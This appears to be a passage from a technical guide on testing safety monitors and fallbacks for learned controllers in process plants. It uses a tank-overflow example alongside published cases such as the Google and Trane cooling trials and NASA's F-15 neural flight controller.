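General-purpose solvers do not always separate this situation from a numerical failure. Autenrieb and colleagues generated 2,560 random problems, of which 1,920 had a solution. One standard solver failed on seven of the solvable ones, all of them close to the point where solutions run out. Their own method solved all 1,920 and correctly identified the other 640 as infeasible. A plant needs to know the difference, because a second algorithm may repair a numerical failure, while true infeasibility calls for another actuator or an outer layer of protection. They also propose a third status, "unresolved",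 for cases in which rounding errors leave the answer open. None of this covers a valve that fails to follow its command, and a solution in one cycle does not guarantee one in the next. (For some linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which the filter always has a solution.)

A numerical reserve is more informative than a yes-or-no check for a safe command. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, subtracts the lowest safe command from the highest, and a negative result means no safe command exists. For the tank, the equivalent is the highest safe inflow minus the lowest inflow the valve can deliver. In the slow-valve run, this reserve falls from 0.040 − 0.035 = 0.005 m³/s at 2.8 m to −0.015 m³/s one cycle later.

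Fikri's results show that a small positive reserve is weak evidence of safety. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot with limited motor torque, the filter kept the robot safe under all 16 combinations of model error, but the reserve fell as low as 0.6% of the torque limit. A campaign that recorded only passes and failures would have missed how small the reserve was. When Fikri replaced the simplified linear model with the robot's full nonlinear mechanics, the filter completed only 8 of the 16 runs and ran out of safe commands in the other 8.

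Many programmers prevent infeasibility by softening the constraint. They add a slack variable *s* ≥ 0, the amount by which the prediction may exceed the limit, and penalise it:

minimise (*u* − *u*₀)² + *ws*² subject to *h* + 5(*u* − 0.02) ≤ 2.9 + *s*

This problem always has a solution. At 2.9 m with the slow valve fully open, the solver returns an inflow of 0.035, a slack of 0.075 m and the status "solved". Unless someone logs the slack, the run looks normal up to the overflow. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) states that using slack variables loses the rigorous safety guarantee.

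A badly chosen penalty makes softening dangerous even when the valve works properly. With *w* = 0.04 and a request for full inflow at 2.9 m, the solution is an inflow of 0.03, which raises the level to 2.95 m although the valve could have closed. With *w* = 4, the solution is 0.0202, almost the correct value. Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid this trade-off by first calculating the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable, then finding the smallest correction. They point out that even this may not bring the plant back within its limits. Their full method also tightens the limits along the prediction and puts a barrier function on the last predicted state, which brings the plant back within its limits if the model is accurate.

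### How a fault shrinks the recoverable set

With a slow valve, the level alone no longer determines whether the tank is recoverable. At 2.9 m, the tank can be recovered if the valve is nearly closed but not if it is fully open, so the monitor must also track the valve's position. The next table assumes a fully open valve that starts to close immediately.

| Closing speed per cycle | Further rise | Highest recoverable level | Closing must start here to stop at 2.9 m |
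|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 m³/s | None | 3.00 m | 2.90 m |
| 0.010 m³/s | 0.05 m | 2.95 m | 2.85 m |
| 0.005 m³/s | 0.15 m | 2.85 m | 2.75 m |
| 0.0025 m³/s | 0.35 m | 2.65 m | 2.55 m |
| Stuck | Unlimited | None | Never |

Halving the valve's speed from 0.005 to 0.0025 more than doubles the further rise. A look-ahead filter designed for the faster speed would therefore fail. In the run from 2.5 m, it would still allow full inflow up to 2.70 m, and the level would peak at 3.05 m, as it did without look-ahead. The recoverable set that engineers calculated correctly for the original valve is no longer valid once the fault slows it.

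### Timing a backup controller

When the main actuator runs out of capacity, a second one may still protect the plant if it acts in time. The 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida, which killed four people, shows what can happen without one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) identifies insufficient cooling of the reactor as the only credible cause. The company ran its cooling components until they broke, and any of several single faults could have caused the insufficient cooling, including a water valve failing closed, a drain valve failing open or a failure of the pneumatic system that moved both.

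*Model-predictive fault-tolerant control of safety-critical processes based on dynamic safe set* (Ranjan and Kravaris, 2024) simulates a continuous version of this process. The reactor normally runs at 468 K, and above 480 K a side reaction can run away. The main controller adjusts the cooling water. A backup controller can also cut the feed, but this disturbs production, so the backup should start only when necessary.

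Their Dynamic Safe Set is a recoverable set calculated for particular controllers, a bounded disturbance and a fault of a certain size. The fault they studied is a preheater that makes the feed too hot. With cooling alone, the set shrinks as the fault grows and is empty above 15 K. With both controllers it still exists at 18 K, and Ranjan and Kravaris took that set as the boundary the plant must not cross. They then calculated how long cooling alone would keep the plant inside it:

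| Feed too hot by | Time until the plant crosses the boundary |
|---|---|
| 20 K | 1.1 hours |
| 18 K | 1.2 hours |
| 15 K | 1.75 hours |
| 10 K | Touches it after 6.5 hours |
| 5 K | Never |

During operation, software estimates the size of the fault. The estimate lags behind the true value, so the software extrapolates it 15 minutes ahead. If the predicted fault exceeds the critical size for the time elapsed, the software starts tracking the plant's distance from the boundary and activates the backup when that distance becomes small. In one run, the feed became 20 K too hot at 2 hours. Tracking began at 2.75 hours and the backup started at 3.05 hours, three minutes before the plant would have crossed the boundary. In another run, with a 6 K fault, the backup never started.

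The method gives engineers a deadline to test against and limits nuisance trips, but the evidence for it is narrow. The proof assumes a sudden fault and perfect measurements of the full state. Ranjan and Kravaris left actuator faults to future work, and their simulated backup changes the feed flow instantly. If the real feed valve took more than three minutes to respond, the plant would leave the safe set in the 20 K case.

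A stuck valve on the tank sets the same kind of deadline. An inflow stuck at *v* m³/s causes an overflow 0.2/(*v* − 0.02) seconds after the level passes 2.9 m. That is 40 seconds at 0.025 m³/s, 20 seconds at 0.03 and 10 seconds at 0.04. A separate shut-off valve that closes 15 seconds after the level passes 2.9 m would prevent an overflow in the first two cases but not the third.

### What to record, and what needs a real valve

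In every cycle, engineers should log the gap between the commanded and delivered action, the solver's status, the slack, and the time left to reach the limit at the current delivered flow. In the slow-valve run, the time to overflow falls from 20 seconds at 2.8 m to 13 at 2.9 m and 5 at 2.975 m. With the original projection, the logged slack would be zero because the model omits the valve's speed, but the gap of 0.015 m³/s at 2.9 m reveals the fault.

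A check that compares the commanded flow with the delivered flow should detect both too little and too much water. Suppose the valve sticks at 0.03 m³/s when the level reaches 2.8 m. The projection permits 0.04 m³/s, so the valve at first delivers too little. A check that reacts to any difference finds the fault in the next cycle, at 2.85 m, with 30 seconds left. At that level the command happens to be 0.03 m³/s, so the difference disappears. A check that detects only excess water misses the initial shortfall and finds the fault at 2.95 m, with 10 seconds left.

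The fault model for a stuck actuator includes the position at which it sticks. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) simulates the loss of one injection well by fixing its control at the minimum, and applies the same restriction while retraining the controller. This is a reasonable test of adapting to a known loss. For the tank, a valve stuck at its minimum is harmless, so a campaign should also include the dangerous end of the range. It should not inform the software of the fault.

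Simulation is enough to test how the software handles infeasibility, slack and a stuck position. It cannot establish how fast the installed valve closes against working pressure, how much it leaks when shut, how much friction it has, or which way it moves when it loses air or power. An electric drive may also slow down when it overheats. Engineers have to measure these properties on the real equipment, and again as it wears, because the look-ahead and the recoverable set both depend on them. Public data can help engineers build realistic fault models. The DAMADICS benchmark combines a simulator of a control valve and its positioner with four weeks of records from a Polish sugar factory in 2001, covering normal operation, natural faults and faults researchers introduced deliberately.

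## How are states outside the training data tested?

A learned controller can make bad decisions even when every sensor and valve works, if the plant enters a condition that the training data did not cover. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution state. It can be caused by a summer hotter than any on record, a new raw material, or a customer who suddenly stops taking the product.

### Unfamiliar to the controller, or wrong in the envelope's model

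Suppose engineers trained the tank's controller only on levels between 1.0 and 2.5 m. At 2.8 m the controller is extrapolating and may request full inflow. The projection handles this like any other bad request, and its arithmetic is as accurate at 2.8 m as at 2.0 m. The plant may run less efficiently, but it stays within its limits.

Suppose the level is an ordinary 2.0 m, but the outflow has fallen from 0.02 to 0.005 m³/s. The projection still uses 0.02 m³/s, so it underestimates the rise in each cycle by 0.075 m. If the controller was not trained on outflows this low, it may keep requesting too much water, and the layer that should correct its requests is using the wrong outflow.

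The envelope's model can also be wrong for a state that was in the controller's training data. This happens if the training simulator varied the outflow but the projection's programmers fixed it at 0.02. Testers therefore need records of both the conditions in the training data and the conditions in which engineers checked the projection's model.

### Creating unfamiliar states

Testers have five main ways to produce such states:

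| Method | Example in the tank | Is the projection's model still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Start beyond the training range | The level starts at 2.7 m | Yes |
| Combine normal values unusually | A high level with a high inflow | Yes |
| Change the plant | Fouling or lost demand reduces the outflow | No |
| Replay a past upset | The outflow follows the record of a day when a downstream unit shut down | Only while the outflow is 0.02 m³/s |
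| Search for the worst case | Software chooses the starting level, outflow and gauge error | Depends on what the software may change |

In a replay, engineers should reproduce only the disturbance and let the simulator calculate the level, since the recorded level reflects the operators' actions.

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues used several of these methods on a simulated submarine cooling loop without pumps. Their controller switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor, to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. Training varied the starting temperature and the tilt of the vessel. In tests, the controller recovered from starts above the limit, and it turned off more heaters when the researchers tilted the loop and then weakened a heat exchanger.

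The researchers also calculated which small errors in the readings would make the controller's choice of action least certain. After an initial transient, a controller trained with such errors of up to 1 K still kept the temperature below the limit when the errors were 4 K, but not when they were larger. This controller had no safety envelope, so the tests do not show whether a projection would have prevented the overheating.

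A simplified copy of the controller revealed that it turned on all the heaters when the two sides of the loop had very different temperatures. Montana and colleagues consider this arguably harmless because the physics of the loop prevents such differences. But a failed thermometer could still produce such readings, so a fault-injection campaign should include them.

Engineers should also check that a larger fault setting produces a larger disturbance. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, checked 54 combinations of fault and simulated task before comparing detectors. They rejected 15, some because the effect shrank as the setting grew. They also chose the fault sizes before running any detector, so their choice could not favour one.

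### Two survivable changes that together overflow the tank

If the gauge reads low by *b* and the true outflow is *d*, the highest level the tank can reach is

2.9 + *b* + 5(0.02 − *d*) m

An outflow of 0.005 m³/s alone gives a level of 2.975 m, and a gauge error of 0.05 m alone gives 2.95 m. Neither makes the tank overflow. Together they give 3.025 m, and the tank overflows because both use up the same 0.1 m margin.

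| True outflow | Accurate gauge | Gauge 0.025 m low | Gauge 0.05 m low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 m³/s | 2.900 m | 2.925 m | 2.950 m |
| 0.015 m³/s | 2.925 m | 2.950 m | 2.975 m |
| 0.010 m³/s | 2.950 m | 2.975 m | 3.000 m |
| 0.005 m³/s | 2.975 m | 3.000 m | 3.025 m |

The table shows the result for the least favourable starting level. With an outflow of 0.010 m³/s and a gauge error of 0.025 m, a run that starts at 2.55 m peaks at 2.975 m. A run that starts at 2.50 m peaks at only 2.95 m because the monitor trips one cycle earlier.

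When both of the larger changes are present from the start, the level rises from 2.50 to 2.85 m in 20 seconds. The gauge then reads 2.80 m, so the projection permits another cycle of full inflow. The tank overflows about 29 seconds into the run, one second before the reading that would have tripped the monitor. Pairwise test selection would include this case only if the list of outflows extended down to 0.005 m³/s.

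A mass-balance check detects the problem in this run. After the first cycle, the level has risen 0.075 m more than the model predicts, which exceeds the check's 0.05 m threshold, and the inlet closes at 2.675 m. But if the gauge error comes first, the level may have settled at 2.95 m while the gauge reads 2.90 m. If the outflow then drops just after a reading, the tank overflows in less than 7 seconds, before the check has new data. The fault model should therefore include the order of the faults.

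A wider margin works in both cases. If the projection assumes the lowest credible outflow, 0.005 m³/s, the tank peaks at 2.95 m even with the gauge error. In normal operation the level then settles at 2.825 m, which reduces usable storage by 0.15 m³.

### Three kinds of detector

A detector turns the plant's measurements into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitor can then switch to the fallback.

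Testers often measure **distance from the training data** with the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (*x* − *m*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*x* − *m*). The vector *x* is the current set of measurements, *m* is their average in training, and *S* describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. Suppose that in training the inflow was usually low when the level was high, with a correlation of −0.8. If the level is two standard deviations above average and the inflow is two below, the distance is 2.1. If both are two above, the distance is 6.3, although neither measurement is further from its own average.

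**Ensemble disagreement** compares the predictions of several models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere.

**Prediction error** compares a model's prediction with what the plant did next. The mass balance is a simple version with a handwritten model.

The tank shows why one detector is not enough. Assume that the software has the level reading and the inflow but no flow meter on the outlet:

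| State of the tank | Distance | Disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level above the training range | High | Usually high | Low if the model extrapolates well |
| Normal level, outflow 0.005 m³/s | Low | Low | High |
| Gauge always 0.05 m low | Low | Low | Low |

When the outflow falls, every model in the ensemble still predicts a rise of 0.10 m at full inflow, but the level actually rises by 0.175 m. Because the models all make the same error, disagreement between them does not reveal it. Distance and disagreement are therefore better for detecting states that are new to the controller, while prediction error is better for detecting a plant that no longer matches the model.

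In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) injected nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander and found a similar division. Detectors that summarised recent readings were best at finding noise and missing values, while one based on prediction error was best at finding gradual drift and other changes in the lander's motion. Delayed readings were hard for every detector to find because an old reading still looks normal.

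*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) detects states outside the training data using only an average and a measure of similarity to that data. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about one six-hundredth of the computation, so it would suit the small computers that run plant controls.

Saxena and Scheinker of Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed using distance from the training data to decide when to switch off a learned controller (*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, 2026). The controller sets 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. A neural network compresses each beam profile from 16,000 values to three, and the software measures how far these are from the training data. As the researchers moved one magnet by up to a metre, the distance grew from about 2–4 to 5–6. This supports using distance as a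 signal, but the published results include no false-alarm rate and no run in which the signal switched off the controller.

### Missed detections, false alarms and delay

Engineers need three numbers to judge a detector: the share of dangerous runs in which it never raises an alarm, the share of healthy runs in which it does, and the time from the start of the fault to the alarm.

How missed faults are counted can distort the average detection delay. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot controllers, averages the detection time only over failed runs that raised an alarm. Mittag and colleagues count a missed fault as detected at the end of the run. If a tank monitor detects five faults after 10 seconds each and misses five others in 240-second runs, the average is 10 seconds by the first method and 125 seconds by the second. The first method is acceptable only if the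 report also gives the number of missed faults.

A detector's scores can also rise during a run without any fault. In the lunar-lander tests, one detector appeared to separate faulty from normal operation, with a rating of 0.90 where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers compared each faulty run with a fault-free twin at the same moment, the rating fell to 0.54. The same problem occurs when a plant starts up, so each test needs a fault-free run on the same schedule for comparison.

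In their later comparison, Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained controllers for each. Four of them cover the main approaches:

| Detector | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay at a 5% false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | 38.5% | 53.1 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 27.1 steps |
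| Prediction error, one model | 24.0% | 11.8 steps |
| The researchers' own method | 12.8% | 11.1 steps |

The researchers' method also uses a model that works backwards from the new state to the old one. This backward model brought no measurable benefit, and the researchers recommend the version without it, which raised alarms about two steps sooner. Averaging the score over 20 steps helped more, although it delayed alarms by about four steps. None of the tasks was industrial, and three of the four faults behind these figures changed only the recorded readings, so the controller never reacted to them.

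A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would be useless in a plant. The tank's software completes 8,640 cycles a day, so the detector would raise 432 false alarms daily. An extremely strict threshold is no better, because it can delay the alarm. In the lunar-lander study, the detector that best separated faulty from normal steps had its threshold set at the highest score in fault-free validation data, and it took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm.

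### Monitors with a controlled false-alarm rate

A newer type of monitor limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however often it checks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the envelope's safety argument. The certificate is a function *B* that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If the plant has changed, *B* may start to rise.

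The monitor tracks a number *M*, which starts at 1 and grows when *B* rises. After each step, the monitor multiplies *M* by 1 + *λδ*, where *δ* is the change in *B* and *λ*, chosen in advance from earlier data, sets how strongly *M* responds. If the certificate is valid, *M* does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when *M* reaches 20.

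The researchers tested the monitor on a learned controller for a robot arm, using six faults such as a rotated command or a constant push. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 22%, with false alarms limited to 10%. A setting that reacts sooner reduced it to 11%, but raised the limit on false alarms to about 27%. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

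The method would also be too slow for the tank. If *M* grows by 25% per cycle, it takes 14 cycles, or 140 seconds, to reach 20, but the combined faults overflow the tank in 29 seconds. The method is better suited to slow changes such as fouling.

The guarantee also defines a false alarm as one raised while the certificate is valid, so it doesn't cover alarms raised when the certificate is invalid but the plant is still safe. In one simulation, the researchers added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region. Those alarms were correct by the monitor's definition, but in a plant each would have been a nuisance trip.

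The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so a plant with daily runs and a 5% limit could have 18 false alarms a year. Spreading a single 5% limit over all 365 runs raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 7,300, and an alarm that took 14 cycles would then take 40.

A monitor can deliberately overestimate risk when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives each transition in its model a range of probabilities and reports the highest risk those ranges allow. This estimate is cautious only while the true probabilities stay within the ranges, and a change in the plant could move them outside.

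### The Google and Trane cooling controllers

Google's cooling controllers are an early industrial example of using model uncertainty to restrict a learned controller. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that software was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, with average energy savings of about 30%. The software eliminated actions with low confidence estimates, and a local control system checked the rest. Operators could take over at any time. Google also restricted the software to a narrow operating range.

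Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind then worked with Trane, which supplies building controls, to adapt the method to commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand changed more often at these sites than in a data centre, and the software had to decide how to run several chillers, the machines that cool the water.

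Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met fixed rules for the equipment. For each combination, an ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the energy use and a value to check against each of 24 limits, such as the highest permitted water temperature. The software added the ensemble's standard deviation to each prediction and discarded the combination if the total broke a limit. For example, with a limit of 45°F and a prediction of 44.2°F, it would keep the combination if the standard deviation was 0.5°F and discard it if the standard deviation was 1.0°F.

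From the remaining actions, the software usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead favoured promising actions with uncertain predictions, to learn from them. Those actions still had to pass the check on limits.

If no action was left, or if the plant exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, control returned to the sequence of operations, the building's existing handwritten rules. Staff at either company could also switch the software off. The list of actions did become empty in practice. The engineers traced this to conflicting limits and worked with Trane to relax them.

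Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, leaving out the first two hours after each handover. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. In the results for one site, it kept within the limits about as consistently as the existing rules.

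These trials are good evidence of energy savings in ordinary operation but weaker evidence about unfamiliar states, because the researchers had no accurate simulator and report no deliberately injected faults. They also could not compare versions with and without individual safeguards, so it is unknown how much the uncertainty margin contributed. They retrained the networks every day, so neither trial tested a fixed controller.

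Before deployment, the team tested the networks by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. Changing a setting barely affected the predictions of early versions. The existing rules had rarely varied the settings, so the historical data contained little information about their effects. Ordinary prediction error had not revealed this problem, because a network could predict the historical data well without using the settings.

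A further test could correct a sensor error that the controller has learned to compensate for. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to obtain 45°F water, the warmest allowed. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce 47°F water. Engineers could inject that 2°F correction in one step and record how long the water stays above its limit and whether control returns to the existing rules.

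## How is the switch to the fallback tested?

A good learned controller rarely trips the monitor, so engineers disconnect its output and instead send the most dangerous command the actuator will accept. If the fallback takes over in time under that command, it will also do so under any milder one. The result therefore doesn't depend on how good the controller is, and it remains valid after the controller is retrained.

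### The worst command

Like an actuator fault, this command must be injected after the projection. Otherwise the tank's level settles at 2.90 m and the monitor never trips.

Suppose they send a fully open command straight to the inlet valve when the level is 2.50 m. The monitor described so far reads the gauge every 10 seconds and trips on any reading above 2.90 m. It reads 2.60, 2.70, 2.80 and 2.90 m without tripping, and by the next reading the tank is full. Setting it to trip at 2.90 m would cause false trips, because the projection holds the level there in normal operation. A monitor that reads the gauge every second and trips at 2.92 m would solve both problems, provided the rest of the switch is fast enough.

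The worst command for one limit may be harmless for another, so a campaign needs several:

| Command sent to the valve | Effect on the tank | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Level rises 0.01 m/s | Whether the switch is fast enough |
| Fully closed | Tank runs dry | Whether the low-level limit has its own trip |
| Opens a little more each cycle | Level rises slowly at first | Whether checks for sudden changes miss a gradual one |
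| Open and closed in alternate cycles | Level swings by 0.1 m | Whether anything protects the valve from wear |
| Stuck at the last value | Depends on that value | Whether the software notices that the controller has stopped |

### NASA's F-15 tests

The best-documented precedent comes from aviation. In the 2000s, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning during flight. The network was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable by comparing the aircraft's response with the desired one and adding corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands. To imitate damage, the flight computers locked one of the stabilators (the moving tail surfaces) or altered the signal to the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wings).

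In the system described in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), the network ran on a single computer with no backup. The monitor and the fallback, a set of conventional control laws, ran on separate flight control computers with four redundant channels, so a crash of the network's computer would not disable the monitor.

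The engineers decided that the worst failure would be a "hardover", a false command that quickly moves a control surface and holds it there. The pilots required that any switch to the fallback change the vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity.

The first monitor had fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration, speed and rate of turn. When the engineers injected a nose-up hardover in simulation, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to a peak of about 10.5 g. A roll hardover never tripped the monitor, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. The engineers judged both responses unacceptable. Lowering the acceleration limit alone could not solve the problem, because the test plan included turns at 3 g and 4 g.

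### How the floating limiter works

The engineers added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checks the network's command instead of the aircraft's motion, so it can act before the aircraft starts to respond. With the limiter, the same nose-up hardover produced a peak of only about 2.3 g.

The limiter keeps a moving window around the command. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the formula for its upper edge *U* at step *n*:

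*U*ₙ = min(*s*ₙ + *w*, *U*ₙ₋₁ + *r*Δ*t*)

Here *s* is the command, *w* is the distance from the command to the edge, *r* is the fastest rate at which the edge may move outwards, and Δ*t* is the length of a step. The lower edge follows the mirror image of this rule.

Small corrections stay inside the window and pass at full speed. Large but gradual changes also pass, because the window moves with them. When a sudden large command reaches the edge, the limiter immediately holds it there, signals the network to stop learning and starts a counter. If the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. The counter prevents a brief spike from causing a needless switch. A fixed outer limit catches a command that drifts too slowly to reach the edge of the window.

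The same idea would work on the tank. Suppose the window extends 0.005 m³/s either side of the command, its edge can move by 0.001 m³/s per cycle, and the fallback takes over in the third consecutive cycle at the edge. The level is steady at 2.90 m with an inflow of 0.020 m³/s when the command jumps to 0.040 m³/s. The limiter allows 0.026 m³/s in the first cycle and 0.027 m³/s in the second, so the level is 2.965 m when the fallback closes the inlet. Without the limiter, the tank would overflow in 10 seconds. The limiter doesn't use the level gauge, so it would work equally well if the gauge were frozen. However, it would also trip when the inlet needs to open suddenly, such as when the tank is nearly empty.

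The F-15 engineers faced the same conflict, because the network needed to make large corrections after damage. They gave the limiter three settings. In pitch, the edge could move at only 1 degree per second cubed before a simulated failure, at 50 to 60 during the next three seconds for most stabilator failures, and at 60 to 90 after that. They also adjusted the settings to the type and size of the failure. This was possible because the flight computers created the failures, so the start of each one was known. The results do not show how well the limiter would have worked after real damage, when that information would not have been available.

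### One injection every half-second

A hardover does more harm at some moments than at others, such as during a hard turn, when the wings and fuselage already carry a heavy load. Larson and colleagues describe how the engineers therefore simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, with the hardover half a second later each time. A 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The manoeuvres included full rolls, 4 g turns and roll reversals at 3 g.

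For a run to pass, the load on every monitored part of the airframe had to stay at or below 80% of the design limit, the largest load the structure is meant to carry in service. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the load model and uncertainty about the network. If a run exceeded 80%, the pilots did not fly that test condition unless further analysis suggested that the simulation's pre-programmed stick movements had partly caused the high loads. In that case, the engineers repeated the runs with stick movements recorded from a human pilot, and cleared the condition if the loads stayed within 80%.

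Two simulations that began in level flight at 1 g show how much the floating limiter helped:

| Simulated damage before the hardover | Peak with limiter | Peak without limiter | Fuselage load without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered canard signal | 2.5 g | 11 g | Over 200% of design limit |
| Locked left stabilator | 2.5 g | 8.5 g | Over 150% of design limit |

With the limiter, the fuselage loads stayed well below 80%, and the rise of 1.5 g was within the pilots' limit. These results all came from simulations, so NASA did not need to risk an aircraft by injecting a hardover in flight.

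The schedule is easy to adapt to a plant. If the tank fills and empties in a 10-minute cycle, engineers can inject the worst command once per run, 7 seconds later each time, so that the injections fall at different points in the 10-second control cycle. This takes 86 runs if the first injection is at the start of the tank's cycle. They should then add runs around the highest peak they find, in case the worst moment fell between two injections.

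### Nuisance trips and differences in flight

In a few of the simulations, Larson and colleagues found the limiter "too efficient" because it switched the network off within a few steps of engagement or during the manoeuvre. This typically happened in pitch with the most severe simulated damage. The shutoffs stopped when the engineers used a pilot's recorded stick movements, because the pilot had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. Using the recording was a reasonable correction to an unrealistic test, but it makes the result depend partly on the pilot's skill.

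Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter caused no nuisance trips during normal flying in the 2006 flights. It did switch the network off a few times during aggressive flying. Bosworth says in *F-15 IFCS* that these were the only safety disengagements. The pilots still kept farther than usual from the other aircraft when flying in formation, in case the network switched off unexpectedly.

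The pilots also switched the network off on purpose during turns, rolls and roll reversals, and found the transitions mild. The measured loads were mostly below 70% of the design limit, the level the engineers had used to select manoeuvres, but those on the ailerons, the roll-control surfaces on the wings, reached 84%. Bomben and colleagues note that the aileron structure was stronger than its actuators, so the actuators would give way first.

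The team had hoped to run the load model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. The engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing them with flight data, and if the model had run on board, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting the flight software.

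The canard failures were milder in flight than in simulation, but with a locked stabilator, pitching motions died away more slowly in flight than predicted. The damping ratio, which is higher when oscillations fade faster, was 0.43 in flight and 0.50 to 0.72 in the simulations. For later flights, Larson and colleagues fed the pilot's recorded stick movements into the simulator, and its response closely matched the aircraft's.

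*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes another surprise, caused by thresholds tuned on a healthy aircraft. To stop the network from reacting to trivial errors, the engineers had it ignore any error smaller than 120% of those seen in simulated flight without damage. With a stabilator locked, one pilot's corrections set off a rolling oscillation, but the roll errors stayed below this threshold, so the network did not make an adjustment that could have restored a normal roll response. A plant monitor tuned only on healthy operation could miss a fault for the same reason.

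Unlike the hardover results, the record of nuisance trips applies only to the network that flew. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the network's internal values did not always settle, especially with the larger canard failures. NASA later redesigned the network. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found that the new version roughly halved the largest roll error in their example, to 7 degrees per second. But it made much larger corrections, which could bring ordinary commands closer to the limiter's edge. After a change like this, engineers should count nuisance trips again with the new controller in charge.

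### A delay budget for the tank

The F-15's first monitor failed because the acceleration kept rising after the trip. The tank has the same problem. At full inflow the level rises by 0.01 m/s, so it must not reach the trip level any later than the full switching delay before an overflow:

trip level ≤ 3.0 − 0.01 × delay

The delay runs from the moment the water reaches the trip level until the inlet has closed. A trip at 2.92 m allows just under 8 seconds, which the engineers might divide as follows:

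| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next gauge reading | 1.0 s |
| Send the reading to the monitor | 0.5 s |
| Confirm it with two more readings | 2.0 s |
| Start the fallback and send its command | 0.5 s |
| Close the inlet valve | 3.0 s |
| Total | 7.0 s |

The level should therefore peak no higher than 2.99 m. This estimate is cautious because it assumes full inflow until the valve has shut. A campaign should measure each step separately, since a fast network can keep the total delay short despite a slow valve, until the network becomes busy.

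If the delay is 30 seconds, the monitor has to trip at 2.7 m. The projection doesn't correct a request for full inflow until the level passes 2.8 m, so the fallback would take over before the projection acted. Every attempt to fill the tank would end in a nuisance trip. The plant would need a faster valve, a larger tank or a lower maximum inflow, because improving the projection wouldn't help.

Other faults shorten the time available for the switch. If the outlet is completely blocked, the level rises twice as fast, which leaves 4 seconds instead of 8. If the gauge reads 0.05 m low, it shows 2.92 m and triggers the trip when the true level is 2.97 m, which leaves 3 seconds. The 7-second switch is too slow in both cases.

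Engineers accept the delay of waiting for two confirming readings because it reduces false trips. Suppose a gauge takes one reading a second, and waves on the water make 1% of readings falsely exceed the trip level. A monitor that trips on a single reading would trip falsely about 864 times a day. If it requires three in a row, and the errors are independent, it would do so about once every 12 days. But a wave may last several seconds and affect all three readings, so engineers should test with noise recorded from the installed gauge.

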